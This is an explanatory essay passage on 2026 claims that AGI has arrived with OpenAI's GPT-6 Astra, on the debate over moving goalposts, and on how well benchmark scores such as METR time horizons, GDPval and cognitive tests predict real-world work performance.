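Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, offer some evidence that different processes can produce the same answers. When people and language models judged the reliability of news sources, their classifications often matched. But when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models classified the source confidently. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismissed the solutions to Erdős problems as a rapid search through existing techniques, sometimes applied to obscure questions. That explanation is much harder to apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge later found with Claude, because the problem was famous and had been open since 1859.

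The wider argument began on 3 September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said the company had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise. He now thought that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

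Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra. Roytburg (2026) gives the number of chips as 100,000 in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Huang promised 400,000 more, and that on the same day OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

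Huang had also declared AGI in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman suggested testing whether AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang answered, "I think it's now", but added that Fridman had not said the company must keep its value (Fortune, 2026). In September he gave no test. Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

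The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, published on 10 September 2026, notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI. It therefore assesses Astra against the many tests researchers have proposed, from the Turing test and the coffee test to Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks. Nobody had tried Astra directly on several of these, and for the Turing test the AGI Society had to rely on results from earlier GPT models.

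OpenAI's figures for Astra ranged from 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, to 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI presented a proof settling the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra formalised and checked it. A company's systems may together have abilities that none of them has alone.

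Brockman had announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, the set of unexplained games on which it beat the typical successful player. ARC Prize, which makes the benchmark, called the result meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra was AGI, and said it had made clear at the benchmark's launch that saturation would not prove this. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. ARC Prize also admitted that it had wrongly expected machines to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could finish the games.

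Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and suggested it was "sort of" here.

On 11 September, in a separate argument over AI's achievements, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but were concerned about the effect on mathematics of companies using those problems as a benchmark. The proxy works well for people, because a mathematician who proves a hard theorem nearly always understands something new and can explain it to colleagues. A machine may produce a proof that nobody learns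 much from. The medallists' standard predates AI's success with these problems. William Thurston, who won the medal in 1982, argued in 1994 that mathematicians should judge their work by how far it advances human understanding, rather than by counting theorems.

### Whether the goalposts move

The complaint that AI's goalposts keep moving dates back to at least 1979, when Hofstadter quoted the computer scientist Larry Tesler as saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites a friend of the writer who thinks that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike or even superhuman. The article adds that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. Hofstadter's explanation is that people want to stay special, so they dismiss each ability as a mechanical trick once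 a machine acquires it.

The other explanation is that the test, like chess, measured less than people had supposed. In both cases people say the test does not count after a machine passes it, so we cannot tell from their reaction alone which explanation is right. We also need to know what they said about the test before the machine passed and why they changed their minds.

People who doubted a test before a machine passed it were not trying to belittle the machine's success. Block published his objection to the Turing test 44 years before GPT-4.5 passed. ARC Prize's caveat also came first, though only by months. Chess is different because Newell, Shaw and Simon had said what a successful machine would mean, and the machine did not bear them out. It is reasonable to drop a stated inference once it has been refuted. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it directly refuted Hofstadter's guess.

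The reason for dropping a test should also count against a person who passed in the same way. If someone won at chess by checking 200 million positions a second, we would be astonished, but we could not conclude that they had good judgement about anything else. Five minutes of small talk with a stranger also tells us very little about how well the stranger reasons. Maudlin's argument implies that we can fairly treat people and machines differently based on how they reached their answers, since a student who got the answers by phone would lose credit too.

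Some objections to Astra do badly on this check. Goertzel told Musser that it lacked a creative spark and did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. The same is true of many competent employees, whom everyone considers generally intelligent. If Walsh's eight-year-old found a gap, that would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability, but no single adult does either. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a better objection. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet, and should learn and reason much better than people after reading far less than they have. No human could meet most of this standard, but people do learn from much less text than language models need, and Chollet had already defined intelligence as efficient learning in 2019.

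The timing of a replacement test also matters, because someone who sets it after machines have passed the old one already knows what they do badly and may choose accordingly. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" after language models had passed the original Turing test. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam openly chose questions that existing models did badly on. A test set this late can still be a good one, but a machine's initial failure on it is no surprise.

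Forrester, a consultancy, accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, saying he had helped develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, then switched to the ten tasks after Huang's announcement. The dates do not support this, since the ten tasks are from December 2024, before that definition and well before Astra. But a critic who has published two standards can still pick whichever one the latest system fails, so it would have been better for Marcus to say in advance which one would settle the matter.

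Marcus also wrote in September, in remarks reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*, that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. That judgment looks too strict for at least two of them. Astra had learned games that nobody explained to it, although they were much simpler than most video games, and it had turned a major new proof into a form that a computer could check. The bet requires 20 such translations out of 20, from different areas of mathematics, and judges decide the result.

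People who announce that AGI has arrived can also change the test, by making it easier. Huang accepted a podcaster's test in March and used none in September. OpenAI has kept the definition in its charter unchanged for years, so it is fair to hold the company to it, but Brockman did not base his claim on evidence that Astra meets that definition by outperforming people at most paid work.

The disagreement is partly about the word "general". Like the Levels of AGI framework, Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how well it performs, and he told Musser that the first large language models were already general. Musser finds that many people now use "AGI" for something closer to superintelligence, so a system could fully meet Agüera y Arcas's standard without meeting theirs.

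## Whether test scores predict performance in real use

Someone deciding whether to hire a person or rely on a machine mainly wants to know how well that person or machine will do the work. Psychologists say that a test has predictive validity if its scores predict something outside the test, such as exam results or job performance. A test can have predictive validity without construct validity, which means measuring the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a child's postcode helps to predict exam results but does not measure any ability.

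### Cognitive tests and job performance

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reported that scores on tests of general cognitive ability correlate at 0.51 with how well people do their jobs. The figure came from hundreds of studies in which the US Employment Service had given workers a set of tests. In jobs of medium complexity, the scores correlated at only 0.28 with supervisors' ratings of the workers before Hunter made two corrections that raised the figure to 0.51.

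One correction was for errors in the ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and Hunter assumed that their ratings would correlate at 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.60 gives 0.36. The other correction was for range restriction. Height matters in basketball, but it predicts success less well among professionals because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, if employers hire mostly high scorers, a test will predict performance less well among the people hired than it would among all the applicants. Hunter estimated that scores varied 1.5 times as much among applicants as among the people hired, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.51.

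Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, rejected the second correction. The employers in these studies had not used the test in hiring, and most of the workers took it after they were hired, so hiring could have narrowed the range of scores only if employers had used another method, such as an interview, that favoured the same people. To justify Hunter's figure, that method would have had to correlate with the test at 0.80 or more. The highest correlations Sackett and colleagues could find between selection methods were about 0.50, which would normally justify a correction of less than 10 per cent. They therefore corrected only for errors in the ratings, added data from other studies, and arrived at a correlation of 0.31. Structured interviews replaced cognitive tests among their top-ranked methods.

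More recent studies give a lower figure still. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship* (2023) combined 153 samples from this century, totalling 40,740 people, and found a correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Suppose an employer picks two applicants at random and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance follow bell curves, that person will be the better worker about 67 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.51, 60 per cent with 0.31 and 57 per cent with 0.22, compared with 50 per cent if the employer chose between them at random.

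Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, blame the supervisors' ratings. In one set of older studies, cognitive tests correlated at 0.27 with ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which someone scored workers as they did parts of the job. Sackett and colleagues object that hands-on tests measure what people can do at their best, not what they usually do. Employers care about both, and a cognitive test may well predict one better than the other. The dispute continues, and several defenders of the tests, including Cucina and Hayes, restated their case in Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

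### Time horizons

Psychologists have had decades to compare people's test scores with their performance at work. AI models go out of date within months, so researchers can rarely make the same comparison for them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to make scores meaningful by expressing them in terms of human work. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time.

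METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled people to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful attempts take. It takes the geometric mean of the times for each task, so one hour and four hours average two hours. For some tasks it uses experts' estimates instead. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. If a model completed 96 per cent of ten-minute tasks, 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 50 per cent of four-hour tasks, its 50 per cent horizon would be four hours and its 80 per cent horizon would be one hour.

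The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work without help. Models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon may also succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

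The people METR pays to do its tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who knew the project might finish much sooner, so METR thinks its times are probably longer than an expert would need at work.

METR's estimates have risen quickly. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she withdrew the forecast as too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was estimated at about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12.

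The figure of 12 hours is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. To find where a model's success falls to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and by then it had few. The times for some of the longest tasks were also guesses, because nobody had measured how long people took. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Later figures have therefore depended on extrapolation. Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's index of its models' abilities to estimate that the strongest available models could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

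Even where there are enough tasks, the time people take to complete them can be a misleading measure of how hard they are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. From 30 minutes upwards, difficulty rose steadily with human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have come from AI passing through the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

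### Tests built from paid work

METR's tasks resemble work, but its staff chose them partly because a program could check the answers. Two other tests use work that people do for pay. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals compare the model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month later, consists of 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and video games. Evaluators judge whether a client would accept the result.

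When GDPval launched, the best model matched or beat the professional in nearly half the comparisons. The best system at the launch of the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Both figures are from 2025 and don't show what current models can do, but the gap between them is still useful for judging whether test scores predict performance in real use.

The tests involve different kinds of work. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the files the model needs, and usually ends in one or a few documents. The freelance projects took people about four times as long on average, and many required sound, video or three-dimensional models. They are also scored more strictly. On GDPval, a model can tie with a professional whose own work has faults, but a client will reject an animation with a missing scene. If a project has ten parts and a system does each part acceptably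 70 per cent of the time, it will get all ten right in only about 3 per cent of projects. The same system might look very capable if someone judged each part separately.

### Work inside AI companies

AI companies can also record how well their models do real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, models that work by themselves, finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

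The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run a finished model for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

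In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates the length of task at which AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Naam puts it at about nine minutes inside Google, and about 16 minutes for OpenAI after allowing for vague requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tests gave lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Some of this gap comes from how people measure time. A company's own researchers know their projects, and Naam reports an estimate that they can be up to ten times as fast as METR's newcomers. Even a full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Researchers may also give agents harder or vaguer assignments as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. But Naam seems right that a time horizon is a poor guide to how long a task someone can safely hand over. It has been a better guide to the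 direction of progress, since OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Tasks that are easy to check

Another reason for the gap is that the tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. Companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. This works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in mathematics and much of coding. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where the results may take years to appear. Benchmark makers also prefer questions that a program can mark, so their tests tend to cover the kind of work at which models have improved most. *Pathways to AGI* makes the related point that people's intelligence often shows most clearly when goals conflict and nobody has explained the rules.

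METR tried to correct for this in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also covered the growing difficulty of measuring those capabilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that required judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

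Earlier that month Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who study the effects of AI on society, had described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's results fit that description, although those results depend on the judgement of its own staff. Test design may also be particularly hard open-ended work, so researchers would have to test other tasks, such as writing speeches or planning a school timetable, separately.

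### Puzzle scores and users' preferences

Scores on reasoning puzzles are also a poor guide to which models people like. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' results on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with their standing on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better with users. The puzzle results also did not match the models' performance on answering questions, extracting names and facts from text, and solving programming problems.

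Dhar and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure how well models do across many tasks. But users' votes are not a good measure of ability either, because people may vote for a friendly or confident answer without checking it, much as interrogators in the Turing test relied on a witness's style. Range restriction may also weaken the link between scores and votes. If a website mostly offers strong models of similar ability, their puzzle scores will predict the votes poorly, even if a much weaker model would score badly on the puzzles and get few votes.

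Dhar and colleagues also propose measuring how success changes as tasks get harder, much as METR's curve does. Two models can have the same average score although one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some easy ones. A person deciding which tasks to hand over would find the pattern of successes and failures more useful than an average. However, someone still has to choose the tasks and rank them by difficulty, and Fithian's results suggest that the time people take is only a rough measure of difficulty.

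### What happened when developers used AI

Studies of software developers come closer to measuring results in use. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output using AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

This is good evidence that AI can help people produce much more code without an obvious fall in quality. It is weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much useful work. Developers who have to double their number of changes can split a large change into two small ones, and a firm reverses a change only if somebody notices a problem and thinks the change is worth undoing.

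Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match. These results could arise even if all the extra code was good. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 go on writing code and 64 on planning, review and testing. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours become 13, and the whole release takes 77. The team can then produce 30 per cent more releases. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the other 64 hours would limit the increase to about 56 per cent. Downloads also depend on other things, such as whether people want more software.

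Human checking can hide an AI system's weaknesses as well as its strengths. If the AI made more errors but reviewers at the firm caught more of them before accepting the code, the share of reversed changes could stay the same. Better tools could have a similar effect, as could developers learning which tasks to keep for themselves.

A weak link between a model's test scores and its results at work could mean that the test measures the wrong thing, that the firm has a bottleneck elsewhere, or that people are using the model badly. Employers have the same difficulty with people, because a clever employee with a bad manager may get poor ratings. A firm could separate some of these causes by randomly assigning different models to similar teams with the same tools and reviewers. If the higher-scoring model made no difference, the firm could repeat the trial with more reviewers before concluding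 that the test was at fault.
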